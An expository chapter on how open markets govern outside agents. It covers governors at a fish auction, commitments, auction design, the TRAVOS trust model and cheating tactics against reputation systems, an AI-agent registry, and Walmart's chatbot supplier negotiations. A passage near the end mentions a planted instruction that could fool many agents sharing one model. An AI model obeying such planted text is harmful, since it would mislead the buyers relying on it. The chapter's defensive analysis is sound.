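An open market has to admit agents written by strangers, whose code it cannot inspect. Noriega's solution was the governor, a program that the market attaches to each outside agent to handle all the agent's messages.

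When the agent tries to send a message, the governor checks it against the agent's role and the current state of the scene. It forwards the message if it is legal and returns it to the agent otherwise. It also filters incoming messages so that the agent receives only the information its role allows. If the agent misses a deadline for answering, the governor sends a default reply so that a slow or broken agent cannot hold up everyone else.

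None of this requires knowing how the agent decides. Noriega argues that governed agents cannot bid early, stall or impersonate someone else, whatever their internal design. The same would be true of an agent that runs on a language model, as long as its moves have to take a fixed form. The market's operators write the governor, so they can test and certify that one program instead of every trader's. Noriega's group built a simpler version, a filter that blocked bad messages but did not send default replies or give explanations.

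Noriega expected markets to send governors out to the traders' computers, because running unknown programs on the market's own machines would be a security risk. But a trader could tamper with a governor on their own machine, so the market still has to check what it receives. A governor also cannot stop buyers from colluding. If two buyers agree by telephone not to compete for the prawns, every message they send to the auctioneer is still allowed by the rules. Noriega deliberately left such coalitions out of the protocol, treating them as something that happens outside the market.

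### Preventing a breach or punishing it

A market can enforce a norm by making a breach impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or by punishing whoever commits one. A buyer without credit cannot bid at Blanes because the handset does not work, but can bid in Fishmarket and then pays a fine or loses its place in the market.

Preventing breaches takes little effort and treats everyone alike, but it also blocks breaches that everybody would welcome. Suppose a buyer has 50,000 pesetas of credit left and would pay 70,000 for a lot that nobody else values above 55,000. If the buyer's handset won't accept the bid, the fisherman could lose up to 15,000. The Blanes market therefore let such a buyer call out for more credit mid-round. If the staff thought the buyer a good risk, they granted it immediately and the auctioneer sold the lot again by voice.

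Punishment allows exceptions like this, but somebody has to detect the breach, and the penalty has to be large enough to deter it. Suppose a fisherman gains 20 by hiding poor fish under good fish, and the staff catch one such box in four. If he loses the gain whenever he is caught, his expected profit from cheating is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × fine, so cheating loses him money on average only if the fine is above 60.

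Blanes had three checks against this kind of cheating. The admitter looked at every box, the auctioneer could split a suspicious lot, and a buyer who found bad fish could return it for a second auction. Each later check took more of the market's time and did more harm to the seller's reputation. That harm was itself a penalty, because buyers paid more for fish from boats they trusted.

There are some norms that neither method can enforce. Blanes fishermen were not supposed to sell outside the hall, but they had reasons to. The hall deducted tax and commission, and because it set no reserve prices, fish might sell for very little on a day with few buyers. The auction system could not detect private sales on the quay. The guild had no mechanism of its own against them and relied on tax inspectors.

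### Commitments

When the auctioneer declares the prawns sold, no prawns or money have moved. The declaration creates a commitment, a record of who owes what to whom and on what condition. A common notation, which owes much to the computer scientist Munindar Singh, has four places:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, what the debtor must bring about)

In the example, the house's commitment to the seller is C(house, seller, prawns sell at price p, house pays 0.98p). A program can follow it through the session:

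| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The seller registers the prawns | Created, but nothing is due yet |
| The prawns sell at 42 | The condition holds, so the house owes 41.16 |
| The seller manager pays 41.16 | Discharged |
| The market closes and the house has not paid | Violated |
| The price reaches the reserve without a bid | Lapsed, and the house must return the prawns |

Commitments suit open systems because they are public. A program can check from the messages and payments whether the house has paid, without having to infer what the house intended. Fishmarket has no four-place formula, but it similarly records obligations in the catalogue and in an account for each buyer and seller, and ignores their private plans. Luck and McBurney, in *Computing as Interaction*, place commitments on a range from informal promises to contracts with penalties.

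Writing commitments out can expose a gap in a deal. Anthropic's agents agreed the sale of a folding bicycle for $65, but two people had to carry it out. Suppose the buyer is committed to pay once she has the bicycle, and the seller to hand it over once he has the money. If both wait, the exchange never happens, yet neither has broken a commitment. The deal needs a deadline, an order in which the two must act, or a third party in the middle. In Fishmarket, the auction house is the third party. It has the fish and the buyer's credit before bidding begins, so a buyer cannot win the prawns and then refuse to pay.

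### Rules under which honesty pays

Mechanism design is about choosing the rules that software then enforces. Billhardt and colleagues count it as the large-scale side of coordination, where a designer shapes the options open to agents and leaves the choice to them. The designer often wants rules under which agents do best by being honest.

The second-price, or Vickrey, auction achieves this. Suppose three buyers value a lot at 30, 24 and 20, and each submits one sealed bid. If all bid honestly, the first buyer wins, pays the second-highest bid of 24, and gains 6. Here is what other bids would bring that buyer:

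| First buyer's bid | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Wins and pays 24 | 6 |
| 30 (honest) | Wins and pays 24 | 6 |
| 25 | Wins and pays 24 | 6 |
| 23 | Loses to the bid of 24 | 0 |

A buyer that bids below its true value can't lower the price it pays, because another buyer's bid sets that price. Bidding too high doesn't help either, since if the second buyer bid 31 to beat the first, it would pay 6 more than the goods are worth to it. Each buyer can therefore bid its true value without guessing what the others will do.

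The falling clock at Blanes does not have this property. A buyer who stops it at 30 for a lot worth 30 to her gains nothing, so she waits, and how long she should wait depends on her rivals. Suppose each of the three buyers knows only that the others' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40. In equilibrium, each plans to stop the clock at two-thirds of her value. The first buyer, who values the lot at 30, stops it at 20, and the house earns 4 less than in the second-price auction.

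On other days the seller would earn more with the clock. When the highest value is 30, the other two values are equally likely to lie anywhere below 30, and the larger of them averages 20. So over many lots the two auctions bring in the same amount. The second-price rule spares buyers the guesswork without reducing the seller's average revenue.

Noriega lists the assumptions behind economists' benchmark results of this kind, including that bidders are indifferent to risk and that no bidder's value depends on what the others know or want. The second assumption did not hold for fishmongers at Blanes, who told the researchers that if the shop next door got good prawns, they had to have some too. When such assumptions fail, even small changes to the auction's rules can change how buyers should bid.

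Buyers must also be able to trust the auctioneer. An auctioneer who reads the sealed bid of 30 could invent a rival bid of 29 and collect 5 more. The published rules therefore make honest bidding safe only if someone can check that the auctioneer follows them too.

### Who writes the rules, and what they miss

Whoever writes and runs an institution may have a stake in the result. The guild that ran the Blanes hall was on the sellers' side, and the auctioneer used his discretion to get higher prices. Noriega thought that such a market still had to look after its buyers, because buyers who trust a "high quality" label will pay for it at once. The need to keep buyers' trust limits what the owner can do, but only weakly where they have nowhere else to buy.

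A market's rules must also comply with the law. In *Governing Governance*, King (2016) built a framework in which a program checks whether one set of rules conflicts with a higher set. If it does, the program looks for the smallest changes that would remove the conflict while staying close to what the rules' designers wanted. King's case study compared European rules on retaining data with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A program can do this only after someone has translated both texts into logic, and much legal argument is about how to read the text.

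Rules in code also fail to cover cases that nobody foresaw. At Blanes the market boss could postpone a session because of a storm, or suspend one when buyers were plainly colluding. The auctioneer could reverse a sale if a buyer had pressed the button by mistake. Fishmarket removed most of this discretion. Its designers wrote the staff's rules directly into the code, which Noriega acknowledges made the staff programs efficient but inflexible. He did not think automation was worth having for its own sake. Software could easily have set the pause between lots, but a good auctioneer adjusts it to hold the buyers' attention, which harms nobody.

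Finally, agents have to share meanings. King's framework uses the philosopher John Searle's "counts-as" rules, which take the form "A counts as B in context C". At Blanes, pressing the button counts as buying the lot while the clock is running. An outside agent has to connect its own actions to the same rules, and it has to know what it is buying. Buyers in the hall could see and handle the fish, and they paid over 30% more for squid from crews they knew packed it in neat layers on ice. A software buyer has only the information on the tag. Noriega suggested starting with goods that a standard description covers fully, such as books, airline tickets and shares.

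Later tools made it easier to set up institutions for other purposes. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) presented software for designing and building them. Each new institution still needed an owner that could make agents use its entry point.

### From one auction house to the open Web

Noriega (2006) compares an institution to "a nicely fenced plot in an open field". Agents on the Web meet in the open field, where no central body controls them and one task may cross several jurisdictions. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) ask how to govern agents under these conditions. The nine co-authors include Munindar Singh and Julian Padget; Padget had supervised part of the Fishmarket programming.

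Norms, policies and preferences can all guide an agent. In one example, set during a COVID-19 vaccination campaign, John cares for a vulnerable relative and wants an early appointment. He is registered with a clinic in one state but lives in another, and his preference is to have the injection near home. Each health service has policies on who qualifies, who may read a medical record, and who may release a batch from the cold store, where a robotic arm fetches the vaccine. Norms also apply across organisations, such as the European Commission's proposal that all member states recognise one vaccination certificate.

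The fish market's methods still work at single points in this system. The cold store can stay locked to anyone without authority, just as the handset blocked a buyer without credit. But no governor has access to John's whole case. His agent reads the eligibility policy and decides that he qualifies, and the vaccination centre has to verify this from records that another state keeps in a different format. If only one of the two states gives carers priority, both systems can apply their own rules correctly and still reach different decisions about John.

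Kampik and colleagues propose a conceptual framework for such cases and a research agenda, but leave much of the problem open. A vaccination centre may have to combine several policies and resolve conflicts between them, and any of these policies can change at short notice when a new variant of the virus appears. The centre has to show that its order of priority is fair. It also has to match patients with doses that spoil soon after thawing, but for privacy reasons it can't store everyone's availability in one place.

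In their assessment, Web-based agent systems did not yet treat norms, policies and preferences as basic building blocks. Industry had barely begun to adopt specialised tools for programming agents, and the older standards for communication between agents had recently received little attention. Companies have since begun to write shared rules on what an agent must prove before it acts for someone. Such rules can settle whether John's agent may book for him, but the two states must still agree whether he qualifies.

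## Deciding whether to trust an unknown agent: the TRAVOS model

The value of an agreement depends on how likely the other side is to keep it. Suppose the buyer of the repaired bicycle, which was worth $100 to her and sold for $75, has to pay first. She gains $25 if the bicycle arrives and loses $75 if it doesn't, so she needs a 75% chance of delivery to break even on average. Buyers at the fish market didn't have to make this calculation because the market held the fish before bidding began. In an open system there may be no such middleman, and the seller may be a stranger. A signed credential can prove whom the seller's agent acts for, but it can't guarantee that the seller will deliver the bicycle.

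Research on computational trust tries to estimate from evidence how likely an agent is to keep an agreement. In *TRAVOS* (2006), Teacy, Patel, Nick Jennings and a colleague presented a model that later researchers have often tested and attacked. They define trust as one agent's estimate of the probability that another will do what it agreed to do.

### From a record to a probability

TRAVOS counts each past agreement as either kept or broken. If a seller has kept m agreements with a buyer and broken n, the buyer's trust in the seller is:

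trust = (m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the starting assumption that every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each kept or broken agreement then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The result is a beta distribution, and the formula gives its average. In effect, every agent starts with one kept agreement and one broken one, so a newcomer gets 0.5, and a single kept agreement raises that only to 0.67.

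The buyer's agent also calculates its confidence, the probability that the seller's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, some records compare like this:

| Kept | Broken | Trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Two of these sellers kept 80% of their agreements, but the one with the shorter record could easily have been lucky. If the agent's confidence falls below a minimum the designer set, it asks others about the seller. Otherwise it relies on its own experience, since asking takes time and the answers may be false.

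### Weighing what witnesses report

If every witness were honest and the seller treated everyone alike, the buyer could add the witnesses' counts to its own. But a witness may be the seller's friend or competitor, so TRAVOS rates each witness by how accurate its earlier reports turned out to be.

Suppose a witness reports that the seller kept 8 agreements and broke 2, which implies a trust of 0.75. The buyer's agent divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands. It looks up the earlier occasions when this witness gave a report in the band from 0.6 to 0.8 and the buyer went on to deal with the agent in question. From the outcomes it builds another beta distribution. The share of that distribution inside the band is the witness's accuracy. The agent then pulls the report towards 0.5, the value for a complete unknown:

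adjusted trust = 0.5 + accuracy × (reported trust − 0.5)

It moves the report's standard deviation towards that of a complete unknown in the same proportion, and converts the result back into counts that it can add to its own:

| Outcomes after similar reports | Accuracy | What "8 kept, 2 broken" counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 agreements kept | 0.54 | 2.1 kept, 0.8 broken |
| No earlier reports | 0.20 | 0.5 kept, 0.3 broken |
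| 2 of 10 agreements kept | 0.01 | Almost nothing |

A witness gains little by exaggerating. If an unknown witness claims 800 agreements kept and 200 broken, TRAVOS counts the report as about 1.5 agreements in total, compared with 0.8 for the original claim.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 sellers and 20 witnesses. Lying witnesses reported the opposite of what they knew, turning a reliability of 0.9 into 0.1. They compared TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System, an older model that discards reports far from the average and so depends on an honest majority. When half the witnesses lied, the errors in TRAVOS shrank as the buyer learned which witnesses to ignore, whereas the older model did not learn. When all 20 lied, both models did worse than a buyer who assumed a reliability of 0.5 for every seller.

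A buyer takes a while to learn how far to trust witnesses. When half of them lied and the buyer had only ten earlier dealings with each, their reports could make its estimates worse than if it had relied on its own experience alone. The problem disappeared at 20 dealings, but a buyer new to a large market has no earlier dealings to learn from.

### Why cheaters change their names

An agent that has kept 2 agreements and broken 8 scores 0.25. If it registers again under a new name, it scores 0.5. Any agent that has broken more agreements than it has kept can raise its score this way. An agent that has kept 8 and broken 2 can break six more before its score falls to 0.5, and then register under a new name.

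Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, measured how much such tactics earn. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 honest, 250 that cheated at random half the time, and 250 that cheated according to a plan. A seller made a profit of 25% of the price on an honest sale, but kept the whole price if it delivered nothing. They tested TRAVOS and four other systems, including their own Basic Trunits, in which a seller stakes trust points in proportion to the value of each sale and loses them by cheating.

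| Tactic | Profit under TRAVOS (honest seller = 100%) | Profit under Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random half the time | 58% | 0% |
| Cheat, abandon the account, open another | 310% | 292% |
| Offer the same goods through many accounts | 318% | 521% |
| Be honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 225% | 35% |
| Several tactics at once, without the many-accounts one | 613% | 578% |

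Most researchers had tested their models only against sellers who cheat at random, and TRAVOS works against those. It fails when a seller makes small honest sales and then commits a large fraud, because it counts a $10 sale and a $1,000 sale equally. Its confidence rule adds to the problem, because a buyer with enough good experience of a seller stops consulting others and so misses their warnings when the seller turns dishonest. Basic Trunits resists this fraud, but it gives new sellers some unearned points, so cheats can still profit by re-registering.

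Two-thirds of the sellers in this market were cheats, which is a severe test. But every buyer reported honestly, so the results do not cover false reports.

In a Sybil attack, one person runs many false identities. These identities can also act as witnesses. If 20 new accounts each report 8 kept agreements and none broken, TRAVOS raises a newcomer's trust value from 0.5 to 0.73, even though it discounts each report. Real accomplices can do the same, or can spread false complaints about a competitor. They can also get a high accuracy rating by reporting truthfully on everyone else before they lie for a friend.

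### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to distrust newcomers. Suppose every agent started with a record of one kept agreement and four broken ones. A newcomer and the agent that kept 2 agreements and broke 8 would then both score 0.2, so that agent would gain nothing from a new name. But an honest newcomer would have to keep 11 agreements in a row, instead of 2, to reach 0.75. An agent with an even worse record would still gain by re-registering.

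Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a cleverer rule could avoid this penalty on newcomers. In their model, randomly paired players either cooperate or cheat, everyone can see the history attached to each name, and new names are free. One solution is for everybody to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, which removes the incentive to cheat without penalising newcomers. However, a single typing error would end cooperation across the whole market.

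A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players take advantage of them. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation. If a share α of the players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the best average payoff, as a fraction of full cooperation, is:

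1 − α / (2 − α)

That is 95% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 86% if a quarter do. The loss is modest in a stable community but grows with turnover, which could be high among software agents that people can create and discard in seconds.

An entry fee makes the dues explicit, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out a poor, honest trader. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an intermediary issue each person only one permanent pseudonym per market. Cryptography can keep the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. The intermediary signs each pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. People could still open ordinary accounts, but others would have good reason to distrust those accounts. The intermediary must be able to tell real people apart, and the market must trust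 it to issue each person only one pseudonym.

*Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, a chapter by Such in the 2013 book *Agreement Technologies*, reviews other defences. One relies on social networks, since a cheat can invent many names but few real relationships. This works poorly in open agent systems, because the principals may not know each other. Another hides the seller's identity from buyers so they cannot target a competitor with false complaints, but a seller can still signal to accomplices, for example by ending a price in a particular number of cents. A commission on every sale makes fake sales expensive, but honest traders pay it too.

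### An open registry for AI agents

In January 2026, developers launched ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can register an agent there, and other accounts can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

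Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a task, and reviewers used incompatible scales. Even under the same label, "review", some rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of an agent's ratings, and the software accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. On Base, it typically cost $0.0027 to push an agent's average past 90. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, so the sums at risk were tiny but still about 259 times the cost of the attack.

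To look for false identities, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer. Reviewers who shared a source made up 73.5% of the total on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without their ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have had none. A shared source suggests false identities but doesn't prove them, since a company may set up accounts for unrelated customers. But many of these groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated.

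ERC-8004's designers did not intend the plain average to serve as a trust score. Their specification warns about false identities and tells users to choose which reviewers to count, but the services that were supposed to rate reviewers did not yet exist. TRAVOS alone would not replace those services for a new buyer, who has no experience with any reviewer. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified payment, replacing the average with a median, and limiting the influence of accounts that share a funder, but they did not test these changes.

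*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the money at risk. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a cheat cannot use extra identities to increase the total trust that honest agents have extended to its part of the network. This looks more robust than trying to detect every false account, though a newcomer still has to persuade someone to be the first to trust it.

### When the model behind the name changes

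TRAVOS assumes that an agent's reliability never changes, an assumption Teacy and colleagues themselves called unsafe in many cases. The operator of a language-model agent can replace the model overnight and keep the agent's name and record. Suppose an agent has kept 80 agreements and broken 20, and its new model keeps only one in five. Its score would fall to 0.5 only after another 100 agreements, 80 of them broken. The buyer's confidence would stay high throughout, so its agent would not ask anyone else.

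The usual remedy is to discount old evidence, as several models described in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) do. If the buyer's agent multiplies all its counts by 0.9 before adding each new outcome, the score falls to 0.5 after about seven deals. However, no record can then weigh more than ten agreements, so an agent that reliably keeps 80% of its agreements would stay near a confidence of 0.58, even after thousands of deals. Discounting can also let cheats recover their scores. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that agents can exploit several well-known trust models indefinitely by alternating good and bad behaviour in suitable cycles.

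Researchers are still working out when an agent with a new model counts as the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) locates an agent's identity in its stored memory, code and unfinished work, and treats the model as replaceable. That makes sense for obligations, since an operator should not escape a debt by changing models. It is a poor basis for carrying over a trust score, because the model affects how the agent behaves. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes running the agent repeatedly on one model to measure how much its behaviour normally varies, then testing whether a new model changes it by more than that. A registry could use this test to decide whether an agent's old record still applies, provided the operator discloses the change.

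Many agents also run on the same model, which undermines the assumption that witnesses' opinions are independent. Suppose ten fully trusted witnesses each report 8 kept agreements and 2 broken. TRAVOS adds these up to 80 kept and 20 broken, with a confidence of 0.99. If all ten run on one model and were fooled by the same misleading delivery notice, their reports may provide little more evidence than a single report, which would give a confidence of 0.58. Sellers that share a model can also fail together, so splitting an order among five well-rated agents gives a buyer little protection if one planted instruction works on all five.

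A shared model can also help an honest newcomer. For an agent with no record, Teacy and colleagues suggested starting from other information, such as its role in an organisation. The records of other agents running on the same model could be used in the same way, which would reduce the newcomer's disadvantage. They should count for less than the agent's own record, though, because two operators can give the same model very different instructions.

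## Automated supplier negotiations at Walmart

Walmart already knew its smaller suppliers, so it didn't need a trust score to deal with them, but it lacked the time to bargain with them. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how the start-up Pactum built a chatbot to negotiate contracts too small to justify a human buyer's attention.

Remko Van Hoek and co-authors described Walmart's first trial in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022). Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes the main results. The trial lasted three months and involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and finance, treasury and legal staff from Walmart Canada. Walmart chose suppliers of goods and services it uses rather than sells, such as carts, store equipment and fleet services. These suppliers had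 signed standard terms, often without negotiation.

### How the chatbot negotiated

Pactum's staff first asked the buying company what it wanted on price, delivery, payment dates and quality. The company also had to say which of these it would trade against each other and which limits the software must never cross. At Walmart, the limits covered payment, termination and the chance of more business for the supplier, according to *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, an article by the head of the supply-chain association ASCM.

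The chatbot then negotiated with a person at the supplier. It asked the supplier to choose between alternatives, which showed what the supplier cared about. It used the answers to look for the deal worth most to the buyer that would still satisfy the supplier. An illustration in Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* shows a supplier whose customer pays after 30 days. The software offers three ways to move to a later payment date, and the supplier accepts 75 days in return for an invitation to bid on every new contract.

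The agents in the ANAC tournament had to guess each counterpart's preferences from its offers. Asking a supplier about its preferences is quicker, but the answers go to the buyer's agent. A supplier that says it could wait 60 days for payment can therefore expect to be asked to wait that long.

### What Walmart gained, and what suppliers gained

Walmart had hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the suppliers and did so with 64%. The average negotiation took 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated, and its payment terms lengthened to an average of 35 days. Talking Logistics reports the 64% as a share of 100 invited suppliers, which would mean 64 deals, while ASCM reports it as a share of the suppliers that took part, which would mean about 57.

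Walmart then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. The best-known later figures are agreements with 68% of suppliers, average savings of 3% and 2,000 negotiations at once. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* traces them to a press release from Pactum, so they are claims by the company that sells the system.

More than 80% of the suppliers found the system straightforward, ASCM reports. They liked being able to make counter-offers and consider Walmart's proposals at their own pace. The share who preferred the chatbot to a human is less certain. Bloomberg reported nearly three in four in 2023, and Pactum now gives 82% on its website. An interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) gives 80% and adds that these suppliers thought the outcome fair. Pactum does not say how many suppliers answered, or whether they included those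 who refused a deal. Many had never had a human buyer's attention, so they may have preferred some negotiation to none.

These figures don't measure whether the suppliers ended up better or worse off. Suppose a supplier sells Walmart $365,000 of carts a year, or $1,000 a day, and agrees to wait 20 days longer for payment. Walmart then holds on to an extra $20,000. If Walmart borrows at 4% and the supplier at 12%, the change saves Walmart $800 a year and costs the supplier $2,400. On its own, the change leaves the two companies with a combined loss of $1,600 a year. The supplier gains only if it gets something worth more than $2,400 a year in return, such as a longer contract, and both sides gain only if that concession also costs Walmart less than $800 a year.

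According to the 2022 article's summary, each side gains something it values. The suppliers' agreement is some evidence for this, since they were free to refuse. But a small supplier may sign because it fears losing a large customer, and satisfaction surveys cannot separate the two motives. To find out whether suppliers gained, Walmart would have had to compare their profits with those of similar suppliers it had not yet approached.

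### How much authority companies give the software

Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, distinguish three levels of authority. Assistants draft terms and flag risks but send nothing to a supplier. Semi-autonomous systems can change a price or accept a clause within set limits, but people make the critical decisions. At the shipping company Maersk, for example, a human expert approves the final agreement. Fully autonomous systems close the deal themselves, as Walmart's does for replenishment terms on frequently bought, low-margin items. Walmart's automated negotiations have therefore moved from equipment for its own use to some of the goods it sells.

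Companies usually begin by limiting the money at stake. *How 3 Companies Digitized Their Procurement Processes* (Van Hoek and Lacity, 2025) reports that the German retailer Otto Group tested Pactum in 2024 with suppliers it paid €100,000 to €250,000 a year. Nearly 65% of the invited suppliers took part, and 70% of the participants signed, or about 45% of those invited. Otto then invited larger suppliers and planned to negotiate prices and bonuses as well as the payment days and discounts it had started with.

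Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, described a similar progression in an October 2026 podcast, reported in Chinese by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first, a client's staff approve the agent's proposal in every round. As their trust grows, they let it negotiate alone over thousands of dollars, then tens or even hundreds of thousands. People stay involved in contracts worth hundreds of millions.

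By November 2026, Pactum claimed to have conducted more than 50,000 supplier negotiations for over 50 companies and obtained more than $21 million in discounts. That is about $420 per negotiation, although many of the negotiations were about payment dates rather than discounts. Where suppliers improved their terms, the buyer gained a median of 30 more days to pay. Pactum also lets a buyer click once to send a new request to suppliers who declined the first one, and each supplier then has to spend time refusing again.

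Such systems are still uncommon. The software vendor Zycus published a 2026 survey of 240 senior procurement leaders in which 82% were open to letting agents negotiate purchases, but only 6% already did so. The consultancy Deloitte found that nearly 40% of business buyers used agentic AI somewhere in purchasing, a much broader category than negotiation, and that buyers were adopting agentic AI faster than their suppliers were.

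### Language models on both sides of a supply contract

Researchers can make the missing measurement in a laboratory, where they know what a deal is worth to each side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain over a product that cost the seller $30 a unit to make and that the buyer resold for $60. The models had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Average demand was either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and only the buyer knew which average applied.

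When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which creates about $2,160 for the two sides to divide. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units, which creates about $960. A buyer with high demand may pretend that it is low in order to pay less. It would then order 40 units and sell nearly all of them, but the deal would create only about $1,200 in joint value, about $960 less than an order of 80 units.

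Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which, after every offer, each side also revises its beliefs about what it cannot see. Fully rational agents in this equilibrium would agree in 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer moves first, its opening offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, and a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts.

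The experiment covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and 9,840 negotiations. The prompts gave the agents the payoff formulas and both sides' cost of delay, and told them to refuse any deal that would lose them money. These are the results of the 2,160 negotiations in the main test, where both sides used the same model:

| Models | Deals reached | Possible value created | Value left after the cost of delay | Average rounds | Deals at a loss to one side |
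|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 1.25 | 0% |

Overall, the agents created 95.4% of the possible value. Most of the shortfall came from poor terms, usually a quantity that was too high or too low, and about a quarter came from failed negotiations.

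Delay appears far more damaging. It destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible value, depending on how patient the prompts told each side to be. But the prompts reduced a side's gain by 10% to 60% for every extra round, even though a round between two programs takes seconds. Liang and Xu call this a stress test. Real losses from delay would probably be much smaller, even in an 11-day negotiation like Walmart's.

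The loss-making deals are a more practical concern. Negotiations involving OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ended in such a deal 36% of the time, and those involving Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B 20% of the time, although the models were instructed not to make them. The rate was 2.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that reasons before it answers. In 109 of the 138 cases for which Liang and Xu give a breakdown, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. Loss-making deals reduced the total value created by only about half a percentage point, because most of what one side lost went to the other. A company that tracked only whether deals were signed, or their total value, would therefore hardly notice the losses.

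The models also divided the value differently. When a model bargained against itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the value with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller against other companies' flagships, so a model that creates nearly all the possible value can still end up with a small share of it.

The patience written into the prompts had a larger effect on the split. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 71% of the value, and an impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40%. The equilibrium shares are 91% and 13%, so the agents stayed closer to an even split than theory predicts. Still, a company can change its share by editing one number in a prompt, and a false number can work better than the true one. When waiting cost the buyer 10% a round, GPT-4o-mini earned its principal more if the prompt put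 the cost at 30%.

These percentages will soon be out of date, and they do not estimate Pactum's error rate. Liang and Xu left out the approval steps and cost checks that companies normally add, and told each agent how patient its counterpart was, which real negotiators rarely know. Newer models also almost always reach a deal but don't get the best price. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which 18 models run a business for a year, only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without agreement. On a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.81, and no model got prices down to the suppliers' cost floor. A high signing rate, like the 64% in Walmart's pilot, is therefore weak evidence of good bargaining.

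### One agent, thousands of contracts

In Walmart's system, the buyer's side writes the agent, sets its limits and chooses the questions that suppliers must answer. A supplier can make a counter-offer but cannot change the procedure. The guild that ran the Blanes fish market also favoured one side, but it needed buyers to keep coming back. A small supplier to Walmart, however, may have no other customer as large.

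Faulty software can repeat a mistake in every negotiation, whereas a human buyer who misreads a contract harms one supplier. If a wrong setting cost each of 2,000 suppliers $500, Walmart would gain $1 million, but no supplier would have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Walmart would record the money as savings. Its staff would be more likely to investigate a mistake in the suppliers' favour, because savings would then fall short.

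Keil argues that even an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk for a company that would otherwise not negotiate. That may be true for a buyer with firm limits, but suppliers bear the risk of errors that favour the buyer. Pactum's incentives in 2021 did not correct this, because its fees did not depend on how suppliers fared. It charged an annual fee plus either a quarter of the buyer's first-year gains, less the annual fee, or $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation.

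Liang and Xu recommend using software to check that both sides profit from every deal made by weaker models. Their program could do this because it had both sides' figures. Walmart doesn't know what it costs a supplier to make a cart or wait for payment, so the supplier would need to run its own check.

Revilla and Saenz hold that the company, not the software, is responsible for an agent's mistakes. They recommend set procedures for review and redress, and safeguards such as telling the other side that it is dealing with AI and how the system will use its data. Pactum records every offer and decision for the buyer's compliance staff and auditors. But a supplier that sees only its own negotiation cannot tell a hard bargain from a fault that has affected 2,000 others. To detect the fault, an auditor would have to compare many suppliers' contracts and look for errors that saved the buyer money.

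## Language-model negotiators in large tests

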